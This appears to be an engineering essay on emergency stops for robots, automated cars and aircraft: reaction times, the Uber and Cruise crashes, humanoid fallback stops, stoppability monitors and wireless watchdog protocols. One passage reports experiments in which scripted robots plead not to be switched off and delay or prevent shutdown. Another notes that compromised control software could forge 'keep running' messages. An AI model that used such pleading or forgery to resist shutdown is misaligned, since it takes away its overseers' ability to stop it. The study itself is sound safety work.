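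### Where the button goes

Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, measured only the time taken to reach and press the stop button. Twelve men aged 21 to 30 held a dummy pendant and kept three fingers on a touch pad while a robot repeated a task. When the robot moved erratically, they let go of the pad and pressed the button. Timing started when they released the pad, so it excluded the time they took to notice the fault and decide. Each man pressed the button 60 times, three times for each combination of ten positions and two sizes. The table shows averages across the positions on each surface.

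| Button position | Half-inch button | One-inch button |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 0.128 seconds | 0.115 seconds |
| Right side | 0.146 seconds | 0.140 seconds |
| Top | 0.166 seconds | 0.160 seconds |
| Left side | 0.167 seconds | 0.153 seconds |

Collins recommended putting the stop on the front, with the other keys, because the hand can reach it without changing direction. He also favoured buttons wider than half an inch. The fastest of the 20 combinations was 0.06 seconds quicker than the slowest, and an arm moving at 25 centimetres per second travels 1.5 centimetres in that time. That reduction is worth having, but it is small compared with the 22-centimetre difference between an average response and a slow one in Sugimoto's experiment.

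The results fit Fitts' law poorly. For any button at least an inch from the hand, the law predicts that reducing the width from one inch to half an inch adds at least 0.05 seconds, but Collins found an average increase of 0.01 seconds. The men may have struck at the button with several fingers instead of aiming for its centre, which would make its exact width matter less.

An emergency stop that is out of reach is a far bigger problem than one on the wrong side of the pendant. Helander and Karwan spent six days with welding robot operators at a factory that made computer cabinets. About 30 times a day, the operators cleaned the welding tip while close to the arm and unable to reach an emergency stop. They were also confused by the different pendant layouts on the factory's two robot models.

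A robot that takes longer to stop needs a button the worker can reach sooner. Ikeda and Suzuki (2015), in *Measurement of Overall Stopping Performance with Emergency Stop Operation Characteristics for Robots*, therefore propose tracking the worker's hand and the robot together with 3D motion analysis, and using the combined result to decide where to put the button.

### Age, distraction and touch

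A second task slows people's responses, and it slows older people's more. *Evaluation of Danger Perception Ability by Tactile Sense of the Aged* (Fukaya, 1993) compared nine people aged 64 to 75 with four aged 22 to 24. Each held a stop button and watched an industrial robot, or rested a hand on it, until the robot suddenly moved. In some trials they also read numbers aloud from a screen, or added one to each digit before saying it. The table gives the average response time, followed by the average plus three standard deviations to allow for very slow responses.

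| Task | Older group | Younger group |
|---|---|---|
| Watching only | 263 / 503 ms | 237 / 489 ms |
| Watching while reading numbers | 377 / 653 ms | 310 / 508 ms |
| Touching while reading numbers | 296 / 539 ms | 225 / 456 ms |
| Touching while adding | 440 / 863 ms | 292 / 564 ms |

Fukaya estimated that a person half a metre from this robot would have about half a second to stop it if it ran away at full speed. Both groups roughly met that limit when they had nothing else to do. When they were also doing mental arithmetic, the slow end of the older group's range was well over half a second. Three of the nine older people were as fast as the students, but Fukaya advises against simply choosing fast workers for such jobs, since nobody can stay at their best all the time. He recommends a device that monitors the machine for the workers.

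Touch worked better than sight because a moving robot pushes the hand and interrupts whatever the person is doing. Hearing worked worst. In preliminary trials with a smaller robot, people who had to rely on its motor noise missed 30 percent of its movements at 50 centimetres and half at 150 centimetres, with no more background noise than in an office.

People in the preliminary trials also responded faster when their hand already rested on the button, taking 0.39 seconds on average, compared with 0.72 when they had to reach for it. In practice, a technician needs that hand for the work. Fukaya tried putting the stop button on the robot's arm, hoping that a sudden movement would press it against the person's hand. This sped up the response slightly, but the arm's movement did not press the button. People leaned on the arm, felt it move and then pressed the button with a finger.

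Beauchamp also found that people responded later, and the arm overran farther, when they were doing a demanding task, when the movement started at the edge of their vision, or when the light was only 10 lux, which is very dim for a workplace. Above 100 lux, more light made no difference.

### Long, uneventful supervision

Almost everyone in these experiments was alert and knew that the robot would misbehave. Helander and colleagues' subjects saw a fault every seven to ten movements. Collins told his subjects that the robot was newly installed and prone to malfunctions, and let them practise 20 stops first. Their reaction times therefore show how quickly people respond when they are well prepared. People who are less prepared may take longer. In Fukaya's preliminary trials, people responded clearly more slowly when the robot had stayed still for more than two minutes, even if they had nothing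 to do but monitor it.

A supervisor of an automated machine may wait hours or weeks before having to step in. The consequences are clearest in the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The ride-hailing company Uber was testing a self-driving Volvo on a fixed route, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's data and a camera that faced the operator.

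| Time before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Radar detects the pedestrian, whom the software classes as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 3.9 seconds | Leaves a curve and enters the straight | Looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Software recognises the coming collision but holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about now |
| 0.2 seconds | Alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown | Looking ahead |
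| 0.02 seconds | Travelling at 39 miles per hour | Takes the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The software had kept reclassifying the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. Each time, it discarded the earlier positions it needed to predict the pedestrian's path.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking. That is longer than the 1.42 seconds in Sugimoto's experiment, so a person with normal reactions could probably have prevented the death. But the operator was streaming a television show on a phone and had spent 34 percent of the driving time looking down. The longest look down had lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during the first lap of the route.

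Uber's engineers had built the one-second delay into the software because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They made the same trade-off as a worker who hesitates for fear of causing a false stop, and relied on the operator to act when the danger was real. The car travelled about 19 metres during that second. If it had braked at the software's maximum of 7 metres per second squared as soon as it recognised the danger, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 17 miles per hour, ignoring the time brakes take to build up force.

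The alert came far too late to help. Even Helander and colleagues' subjects, who were waiting for a fault, needed 0.25 seconds for the fastest arm. Earlier in the same trip, the system had warned the operator, who took control three seconds later, that it was switching itself off. At 45 miles per hour, a car covers 60 metres in that time. This is one instance, and nothing suggests it was urgent, but it shows how much longer an alerted takeover can take than a laboratory reaction.

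The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system less carefully than it needs. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one, and supervisors rarely looked at the camera recordings of operators. The company had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that these systems could have prevented the collision or made it less severe.

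Research cited by the NTSB found complacency in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants. People were worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom failed. A more reliable controller can therefore make its human supervisor less reliable. Suppose a controller makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 hours and its supervisor misses one in ten. One mistake then gets through every 10,000 hours. If engineers make the controller ten times better but the supervisor then misses half of its mistakes, one gets through every 20,000 hours, so the tenfold improvement only halves the rate of uncaught mistakes.

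After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and began to monitor operators' attention in real time. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and phased out the one-second delay. The braking changes are more dependable because they work even when nobody is watching. According to Fukaya, some inspection departments keep people alert by adding faulty items to the ones they inspect, so that finding a fault remains a normal part of the job. Unannounced stop drills could do the same for someone who supervises a machine, though each drill would interrupt the work. A person who supervises many machines at once has even less attention for each.

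### Reluctance to switch off a robot

A person may notice a problem, have plenty of time and still not want to switch the machine off. Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* with the iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable face. Each participant played the code-breaking game Mastermind with it for eight minutes. The robot gave either good or bad advice and was either polite or pushy. The experimenters had told participants that switching it off would erase its memory and personality forever. When participants were told to switch it off, the robot begged to stay on, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial.

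All the participants switched it off, but some took much longer than others:

| Robot | Participants | Average time to switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice, polite | 8 | 34.5 seconds |
| Good advice, pushy | 8 | 15.3 seconds |
| Bad advice, polite | 11 | 17.7 seconds |
| Bad advice, pushy | 11 | 11.8 seconds |

Turning the dial took less than two seconds on average, so nearly all of this time passed before people began turning it. Bartneck and colleagues interpret the hesitation as a sign that people saw the intelligent, agreeable robot as more alive. The experiment supports this only weakly, because they used hesitation to measure how alive the robot seemed, and participants might also have waited out of curiosity about what a clever, friendly robot would say next. The researchers urge great care because the groups were small. They excluded 11 of their 49 participants, mostly because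 of a software error. In the group with the longest delay, individual times varied so much that the true average could easily be 20 seconds or 50.

In a later experiment with Nao, a small humanoid robot, some people refused to switch it off. According to Slashdot's *new study finds its harder to turn off a robot*, 43 volunteers heard the robot plead that it was afraid of the dark, and 13 of them left it on. The other 30 took about twice as long to switch it off as people who heard no plea. The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive* (2018) reports that the most common reason for leaving it on was pity, followed by not wanting to act against the robot's will. A couple of people just did not want to spoil the experiment. Unlike in the iCat experiment, friendliness did not make people more reluctant to switch the robot off, so it is unclear which traits make people hesitate.

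Neither robot was endangering anyone. A worker whose colleague is trapped would probably ignore a machine's objections. Reluctance to press the button is more likely to matter when the danger is uncertain, as when a household robot behaves oddly but has not hurt anyone. In signal detection terms, sympathy makes a false stop seem worse, so the person waits for stronger evidence. Out-of-band wiring cannot prevent this, because the machine's speech affects the person before anyone touches the button. A designer can at least keep a machine from talking about being switched off, and can tell users truthfully that a stop erases nothing.

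## When cutting the power is dangerous

Cutting the power to some machines creates a new danger, so a person has good reason to hesitate before pressing the emergency stop. A walking robot falls over, a car that stops suddenly on a motorway may cause a crash behind it, and an airliner cannot stop in mid-air. These machines have an active safe state, which lasts only as long as some part of the control system keeps working. A standing humanoid needs electricity, sensors and software to stay upright, unlike a welding arm, whose brakes hold it in place without any of them.

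When cutting the power is dangerous, an emergency stop has to start a manoeuvre instead. The manoeuvre relies on the machine's own motors, and often on the same computer whose fault caused the emergency. In automated driving, engineers call the goal of the manoeuvre a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, cautions that this name overstates the safety achieved. The engineering body SAE defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the lowest possible level.

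### Why a walking robot falls

Ding and colleagues built a work cell for a Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall that carried small cubes between two stations along a conveyor. The conveyor closed off most of the 3-by-1.5-metre workspace, and a light curtain guarded the open side. If someone crossed the curtain or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent the robot a stop command by radio. The command left the robot's power on and made its balancing software bring the robot to a halt and keep it standing still.

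A humanoid robot stays upright because its motors constantly correct the angles of its ankles, knees and hips. Without power, the joints go slack and the robot falls. Brakes that lock the joints, like those on a factory arm, would not solve this, because a walking robot is often partway through a fall and needs to take its next step to stop it.

A simple model treats the robot as a weight at height h on top of a light leg. If the weight is moving forward at speed v, the robot can come to rest by placing its foot at a distance x ahead of the weight:

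x = v × √(h ÷ g)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For a weight 0.7 metres up and moving at 0.5 metres per second, x is about 13 centimetres. Engineers call the spot at x the capture point.

The time needed to stop therefore depends on the phase of the step. When both feet are on the ground, the robot has a wide base and can slow down quickly, but if one foot is in the air, it generally has to finish the step before it can stand still. An emergency can happen in any phase, so Ding and colleagues size the safety distance for the phase from which stopping takes longest.

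Braking harder can also make a stop more dangerous. On a fixed arm it only shortens the movement, but it can tip a humanoid too far to recover and cause the fall that the stop was meant to prevent.

A software fault, a lost sensor signal or a hard push can still topple the robot after a successful halt. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their stop to category 1, which cuts power after a controlled halt. But as long as the robot needs power to stand, the stop is closer to category 2, which leaves the power on.

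### How long the stop takes

Ding and colleagues break the response into six stages. Some of the times come from data sheets or settings, and they measured the others.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects someone | 11 ms |
| Safety input registers the signal | 4 to 10 ms |
| Safety controller runs its program | 15 to 40 ms |
| Radio carries the command | 30 to 39 ms normally, 192 ms at most |
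| Robot receives the command | 5 to 20 ms |
| Robot comes to a balanced stand | 300 to 1,000 ms |

With the slowest figure for each stage and normal radio delay, the total is 1.12 seconds, which matches the worst case of about 1.1 seconds that Ding and colleagues report. But the watchdog, a timer that starts a stop when no valid message arrives in time, allows a radio delay of up to 192 milliseconds, which raises the total to 1.27 seconds. This is the better figure for a safety calculation because Ding and colleagues treat the watchdog limit as the upper bound on the radio delay.

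They do not give a safety distance, but ISO's rule for light curtains provides one. At a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a person covers 1.79 metres in 1.12 seconds. If the curtain needs the same 128-millimetre allowance as in the earlier press example, it has to be 1.92 metres from the nearest place the robot can reach. The watchdog limit increases that distance to 2.16 metres. Both distances are longer than the shorter side of the workspace. The ABB arm's 0.40-second stop required only 64 centimetres.

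The robot may also be walking towards the curtain. At 0.5 metres per second, it would travel about another 30 centimetres if it began slowing after 0.12 seconds and then came to an even stop over one second. Ding and colleagues limit this extra distance by restricting the robot's speed and the points it walks between.

### The link without a certified failure rate

The robot's own stop takes up nearly nine-tenths of the 1.12 seconds, and nobody has established how reliable it is. Until the command leaves the safety controller, it passes only through certified devices, whose combined failure rate engineers can calculate with the usual methods. Then a program on the robot's ordinary computer receives the command and passes it to Unitree's proprietary balancing software.

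The computer and the balancing software have no certified failure rates, so the complete safety function has none either. Siemens' hardwired emergency stop uses two monitored contactors instead of a computer and balancing software. Ding and colleagues call the difference between the two designs the fail-passive gap, because machine-safety standards assume that a machine without power is safe.

They did test what happens when the robot loses contact with the safety controller. They ran three trials each of switching off the radio access point, disconnecting an antenna, disconnecting the wired link and stopping the safety controller. In all 12 trials the robot came to a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. The fail-safe principle can therefore work for a machine that has to keep its power.

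However, 12 trials are too few to show that falls are rare. If the robot fell in one stop out of five, it would still complete 12 trials without a fall about 7 percent of the time. To show with 95 percent confidence that it falls in fewer than 1 stop in 100, the researchers would need about 300 stops in a row without a fall. They also tested only lost communication, not a fault in the balancing software. For now, Ding and colleagues recommend keeping the walking speed low enough for the robot to recover its balance, and using physical protection against falls.

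### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

Even without a certified stop, engineers may be able to tell when one is likely to fail. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, train a neural network to estimate this while the robot works. They define the stoppability of a state x, which describes the robot's position and movement at one moment, as:

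V(x) = the probability that, starting from x, the robot reaches a stable stance within a time limit, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint-limit violation on the way

A state counts as stoppable if the probability V(x) is at least α, a threshold the designers choose. This probability applies to one particular fallback controller, the program that carries out the stop, so a better fallback would make more states stoppable.

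In this case the fallback brings the robot to an upright stance with both feet on the ground and its arms beside its body. Operators can then attach a support harness and safely cut the power, according to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits*. Returning to that stance can be risky if people are close by, the floor is slippery or the robot is holding something. The fallback used by Sun and colleagues ignores the surroundings, so the robot may swing an arm into a conveyor.

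Calculating V(x) exactly is impractical for a robot with 29 joints, and testing thousands of stops on a real one would damage it. Sun and colleagues instead recorded the robot's states during ordinary work, loaded them into a simulator, and ran the fallback from each state to see whether it succeeded. They then trained the network on these yes-or-no results to estimate the probability of success.

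Most states in ordinary work are easy to stop from, so training on them improves the network little. After each round of training, the researchers therefore collected more states from the parts of the task where the network's errors were largest and trained it again. With 7,339 simulated stops, the network caught 87.9 percent of unsafe states, compared with 78.3 percent for a network trained on 7,212 evenly spaced states. Even spacing needed 12,564 stops to reach 89.2 percent.

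The threshold determines how many dangers the monitor misses and how many false alarms it raises. The table gives the simulation results. A lower threshold is more cautious in this test, apparently because the network's output measures danger rather than safety.

| Threshold | Unsafe states caught | Safe states accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| 0.49 | 98.4% | 78.6% |
| 0.51 | 96.5% | 88.3% |
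| 0.53 | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| 0.55 | 89.1% | 96.8% |
| 0.57 | 81.5% | 98.9% |

On five new runs of a real Unitree G1, the monitor caught 94.1 percent of unsafe states and accepted 70.0 percent of safe ones. The researchers determined which states were unsafe by replaying the robot's recorded states in the simulator and running the fallback there, without stopping the real robot. The test therefore shows that the monitor can predict the simulator's result from real movements, but it does not establish that the real robot would have stayed upright.

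It also provides little evidence about stopping mid-step, because in most of the unsafe states the legs stayed still and the upper body hit something during the stop. Falls mattered more when the researchers raised the friction of the simulated floor. The fallback's sudden braking then tipped the robot over the edges of its feet, and the monitor caught only 74.7 percent of unsafe states, down from 88.8 percent under default conditions.

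Sun and colleagues want the monitor to stop the robot automatically before it reaches a state from which it can't stop safely. The main obstacle is that a robot that stopped at every alarm would rarely finish its task. About 30 percent of the states in their simulated tests were unsafe, mostly while the robot was picking up or putting down an object. With that share, the most cautious setting would flag 56 percent of all states, and nearly half of those alarms would be false.

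The current version instead warns a human operator, but someone may still have to press the button while the robot is in an unsafe state. Sun and colleagues suggest a second recovery controller that first moves the robot to a state where the fallback works. This could prevent a fall or collision, but it would lengthen a stop that already takes about a second.

### Does the monitor meet SIL 2?

Sun and colleagues argue that catching more than 99 percent of unsafe states satisfies the risk reduction that SIL 2 requires. The monitor's miss rate does appear to fall within the SIL 2 range. At its most cautious setting, it missed about 1 unsafe state in 160, and SIL 2 allows between 1 failure in 100 demands and 1 in 1,000 for functions that are rarely needed.

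That figure comes from the simulator. On the real robot's recorded movements, the monitor missed about 1 in 17 unsafe states, which would fall in the range for SIL 1. On the high-friction floor it missed 1 in 4, which is too many for any SIL. A more cautious threshold would reduce misses but cause more false alarms, and the monitor already rejected 30 percent of safe states on the real robot.

The scale for rarely needed functions is probably the wrong one anyway, because this robot enters unsafe states as part of its normal work. For functions in frequent use, SIL 2 allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. If the robot entered an unsafe state 20 times an hour and the monitor missed 1 in 160, the monitor would miss one every 8 hours. A miss does harm only if the robot has to stop at that moment. Even if that happened in only 1 miss out of 10,000, a stop would go wrong about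 once in 80,000 hours, more than ten times as often as SIL 2 allows.

The SIL would also have to cover the sensors, the computer, the motors and the fallback. Even if the monitor correctly classified a state as stoppable, the robot could still fall, because the definition of stoppable accepts some chance of failure. A few months later, Ding and colleagues concluded that such a monitor can reduce the remaining risk but does not by itself provide the failure rate needed for certification. Three of the Siemens researchers worked on both papers, so part of the same team took this more cautious position. The monitor is better seen as a promising warning device than as a SIL 2 safeguard.

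### Kneeling, collapsing and staying behind barriers

Some humanoid robots now weigh nearly 200 pounds (90 kilograms), enough to crush someone they fall on. Manufacturers told the *Wall Street Journal*, in the article carried by Mint, that they knew of no serious injury or death caused by a humanoid. This is limited reassurance, because the robots are only starting to enter workplaces and some work behind barriers.

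Agility Robotics, an American company, makes Digit, a humanoid robot that works in warehouses and factories. The company's *Built for the Real World* describes an earlier version that fell over if it lost communication with a safety controller outside the robot. Agility Robotics then put a safety controller on the robot itself and added a category 1 stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the onboard controller's safety functions are rated PL d. That rating does not show how often the robot keeps its balance during a stop, and Agility Robotics still kept every Digit it deployed behind physical barriers.

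A category 1 stop ends with the power off, so the robot must first reach a posture in which losing power does little harm. Sitting or kneeling is a natural choice because the body is already close to the ground. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, monitors its surroundings for people and can move out of their way, stand still or sit down. In the company's video, it drops to its knees when someone comes round a corner. Agility intends this model to work near people without barriers. Getting down safely still requires working legs and balance control, so kneeling helps when a person comes too close but may not be possible after a serious fault.

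David Reger, founder of the German company Neura Robotics, told the *Wall Street Journal* that its 176-pound (80-kilogram) robot first tries to recover its balance if, for example, a knee stops responding. If it cannot, it collapses onto itself like a building in a controlled demolition. A robot that topples at full length can hit someone more than a metre away. Folding up makes it land mostly where it stood, which protects people a short distance away but not someone right beside or underneath it.

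Other manufacturers avoid the problem by using wheels instead of legs. Dexmate mounts long arms on a wheeled base that holds the battery and electronics, which keeps the center of gravity low. Co-founder Yuzhe Qin says the robot will not fall. On flat floors without stairs, a wheeled base is probably the easiest way to make cutting the power safe, although designers still have to consider what the arms might drop.

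### The Cruise car that moved after a crash

A car stays upright without power, but it can stop in a bad place. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, therefore ranked its cars' internal failures in five levels. A car with a minor fault finished its shift, one with a mid-level fault pulled over, and one whose main driving system failed completely stopped quickly in its lane. This order makes sense for faults inside the car, because a car that can still drive safely should get out of traffic.

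On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car then pulled over with her underneath it. Cruise commissioned investigations from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent, and filed both with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). Exponent used the car's recorded data to reconstruct the nine seconds after the pedestrian was thrown into its path, and Koopman reports when the remote staff connected.

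| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 miles per hour |
| 1.78 seconds | The car comes to a stop with the pedestrian underneath |
| 1.83 seconds | The car starts to pull over |
| 3.8 seconds | Traction control reacts as the pedestrian's body resists the car's movement |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connect to the car, which is already moving |
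| 5.8 seconds | A mismatch between the wheels' rotations triggers a stop |
| 8.8 seconds | The car comes to its final stop |

The car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. According to Exponent, two errors contributed. The software was designed to pull over after a side collision, but to make an emergency stop and stay there after a frontal one. It wrongly concluded that something had struck the side of the car. It had used its tracking of nearby objects just before the impact to work out which side was hit, but the pedestrian was lying on the ground and the laser sensors could detect only one raised leg.

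The car was also already in the outermost lane, where it was allowed to stop. But its map showed the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so the software kept searching for a better place to stop.

Exponent found no broken sensor, failed computer or software malfunction that could have contributed. The parts worked as designed, but the design was wrong for the situation, so a failure-rate calculation like the one for contactors would have missed the danger. A check comparing wheel rotations stopped the car, which never recognised that a person was underneath. Without that check, Koopman notes, the car might have continued dragging the person for up to 100 feet.

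Koopman mainly criticizes the car for waiting only a twentieth of a second before moving again. The remote staff could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over by the time they connected. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote help, and should not move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath. The case for moving is that stalled robotaxis had blocked streets and emergency vehicles in San Francisco, and Koopman suspects that criticism of this influenced the design. Still, a short wait only delays other drivers a little, while moving can turn a survivable injury into a fatal one. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on.

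Cruise paid for both investigations, neither of which covered its wider safety practices, and Exponent's published analysis has many redactions. Koopman recommends assuming that both investigations present the company as favourably as possible. This caution matters less for the sequence of events, which comes from recorded data, than for Exponent's opinion that a human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too.

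Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software's response to collisions. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the US road-safety regulator's summary of its investigation, quotes Cruise as saying that a car with the update would have stayed still. NHTSA closed the case in January 2025, after Cruise had ceased operating.

### The trim motor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

Unlike the Cruise car, which should have stayed still, an aircraft in flight cannot stop. On 10 March 2019, the pilots of an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX used the correct switches to stop a dangerous automatic system, but they then lacked the strength to undo what it had already done. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

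The system, called MCAS, could push the nose down by using an electric motor to tilt the horizontal part of the tail, an adjustment pilots call trim. According to the April 2019 preliminary report by Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, a faulty reading from one sensor activated MCAS. MCAS moved the trim from 4.6 units to 2.1 (a lower number means more nose-down). The pilots partly corrected this with electric switches on their control columns, but MCAS then moved the trim down to 0.4. The pilots brought it back up to 2.3 and cut the power to the motor.

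The cutout stopped the next MCAS command from moving the tail. But the trim was still well below where it had started, and both pilots had to pull on their control columns to keep the nose up. The first officer tried the backup, a cockpit wheel that moves the tail through cables, and reported that it was not working. The aircraft was flying faster than its normal maximum, with the engines still near take-off power, and the force of the air on the tail made the wheel extremely hard to turn.

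More than two and a half minutes after the cutout, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim movements, which means the motor had power again. About five seconds later, MCAS activated for the last time and pushed the nose down.

The US National Transportation Safety Board later argued that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures. After an earlier 737 MAX crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration had told pilots they could use the electric trim to relieve the forces on the control column before cutting the power. This sequence resembles a category 1 stop, except that a machine follows the sequence automatically, while the pilots had to remember it during an emergency with several warnings sounding.

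The switches also cut off more than necessary. The *Seattle Times* reported in May 2019 that on the previous generation of 737, one of the two cutout switches disabled only the automatic trim and left the pilots' electric trim switches working. On the MAX, either switch disabled both. With the older arrangement, the Ethiopian crew could have disabled MCAS and still used the motor to raise the nose. Boeing later changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors and cannot push the nose down further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the control column.

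## Stopping machines at a distance

The Ethiopian pilots could reach the switches that cut power to the trim motor, but someone supervising a mobile robot or a driverless taxi often cannot reach the machine. The stop signal then has to travel by radio, and the link may fail just when someone presses the button.

*Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Bremers and colleagues, 2024) describes two robotic trash barrels that researchers drove around public squares in New York by remote control. In early tests, a robot could leave radio range just before the stop command arrived, and its motor controller then kept carrying out the last command it had received.

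### How a wireless stop works

A remote emergency stop can use the same fail-safe principle as a wired one. The remote unit sends regular "keep running" messages, and each valid one restarts a watchdog timer on the machine. If the timer runs out, the machine stops. Pressing the button ends these messages and sends a "stop" message, which normally stops the machine before the timer runs out. If the "stop" message is lost, the watchdog stops the machine a little later.

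Bu and colleagues put the watchdog on the motor controller, where it shut down the motors after one second without a message. They also made operators hold down a button to drive, so letting go stopped the robot. Remote emergency stops can be cheap. *Athena* (Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a 50-kilogram rescue robot, built from about €83 of parts.

The watchdog must respond only to genuine, current messages. Beuster, Cammin and colleagues (2024), in *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop*, describe a portable button for several robot cells that uses these checks:

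| Problem | How the receiver detects it |
|---|---|
| Messages stop arriving | The watchdog runs out |
| An old message arrives again, or one arrives out of order | Its sequence number is wrong |
| Interference changes the content | The checksum, a number calculated from the content, no longer matches |
| A message from another device arrives | Its address is wrong |
| Someone forges or alters a message | The authentication code, which requires a secret key, is wrong |

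A 32-bit checksum misses about one in 4.3 billion randomly corrupted messages. If a remote stop button sent 20 messages a second and interference corrupted one in 1,000, a corrupted message would pass the checksum about once in 6,800 years. That message would do harm only if it also had the right sequence number and wrongly told the machine to keep running.

As with a wired button, a person at a distance should not be able to restart the machine. According to Automation World, the safety equipment maker IDEC sells a system that lets people stop a machine remotely but requires a manual reset before the machine can run again.

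### Choosing the timeout

A short timeout stops the machine quickly when the link fails, but it also causes false stops when a few messages go missing. Suppose a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second expects a message every 10 milliseconds, and the radio loses one message in 1,000 at random.

| Missed messages before a stop | Extra travel | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 cm | 360 an hour |
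| 2 | 3 cm | One every 3 hours |
| 3 | 4.5 cm | One every 4 months |
| 100 | 1.5 m | Practically none |

By this calculation, three missed messages would be a good limit. But some industrial equipment cannot wait that long. *Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications* (2018) describes mobile control panels that send a message every 4 to 8 milliseconds, with timeouts usually below 30 milliseconds and sometimes below 10. With the shortest timeouts, one lost message can stop the machine.

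Real radio links also lose messages in bursts, for instance when a truck passes between the antennas. A burst of 50 milliseconds would trigger a stop at any of the first three settings in the table, so engineers have to measure the longest delays on a link as well as the average delay.

Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl (2026), in *Converging Safety and Security*, did this in an office with other Wi-Fi networks running. They timed 10,000 message cycles for each of five configurations on each type of link. These are the results for the basic safety configuration, without encryption:

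| Link | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ethernet cable | 4.3 ms | 8.3 ms |
| Wi-Fi 6 | 5.5 ms | 85.9 ms |
| Private 5G | 27.0 ms | 52.4 ms |

Wi-Fi was about five times faster than 5G on average, but its worst delay was much longer. A 65-millisecond timeout would have caused at least one false stop in every Wi-Fi run and none in the 5G runs. If messages came every 50 milliseconds, as the test sensor's readings did, each 10,000-cycle run would last about eight minutes, so a robot on that Wi-Fi link would stop for no reason several times an hour. The results favour 5G, but its five runs would total only 42 minutes, too short to predict false stops over a working year.

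The delay also affects how far people must stay from the machine. *Measurements of the Safety Function Response Time on a Private 5G* (2024) reports a related test in which the complete chain, from a wireless button or light barrier to the output, responded within 99 milliseconds in more than 99 percent of cases and took at most 113.5 milliseconds. A hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 23 centimetres in that maximum time, and the paper gives a minimum safety distance of 30 centimetres. A machine's braking time would increase this distance.

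A portable button also loses its connection briefly when its user walks from one radio cell to the next, because it has to disconnect from the first transmitter before it connects to the second. The button tested by Beuster, Cammin and colleagues took about half a second to connect with a good signal, but an average of 2.9 seconds and up to 5.9 with a very weak one. If the timeout is shorter than this gap, the machine stops every time the user changes cells. A longer timeout delays the stop after a real failure, and even half a second lets a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travel 75 centimetres. Beuster and colleagues suggest fitting two radios, so that one can connect before the other disconnects.

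### Safety messages on an ordinary network

Engineers call a network used in this way a black channel, because the safety calculation assumes nothing about how well it works. The devices at each end do all the checking, so the switches, cables and radios between them need no safety rating. If these lose or corrupt messages, the machine stops more often than necessary, but it does not miss a real stop. Safety over EtherCAT, one such protocol, is certified for functions up to SIL 3 whatever network carries it, according to Control Engineering's *Black-channel approach to functional safety*.

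The term "out-of-band" can be misleading here, because a safety message may share its radio and cables with ordinary commands and may pass through the computer that runs the control software. If that computer crashes or blocks the message, the watchdog stops the machine.

Forgery is the greater concern. Sequence numbers and checksums follow published rules, so faulty or compromised software could in principle produce a valid "keep running" message after someone has pressed the button. An authentication code prevents this if the control software has no access to the secret key. A networked stop can therefore reasonably count as out-of-band if the control software cannot forge its messages, even if it can delay or block them, and if separate hardware on the machine checks the messages and cuts the power. The humanoid tested by Ding and colleagues stopped in a stable standing position after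 losing its link, but it did not meet the second condition because its ordinary computer received the command and carried out the stop.

Authentication adds little delay, but it makes messages longer, so fewer devices can share a radio track. In the 2026 tests by Beuster and colleagues, it added 0.36 milliseconds on the short-range radio link. Eight devices could share one track without safety features, four with them, and two when each message also carried an authentication code.

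### When the operator loses the remote control

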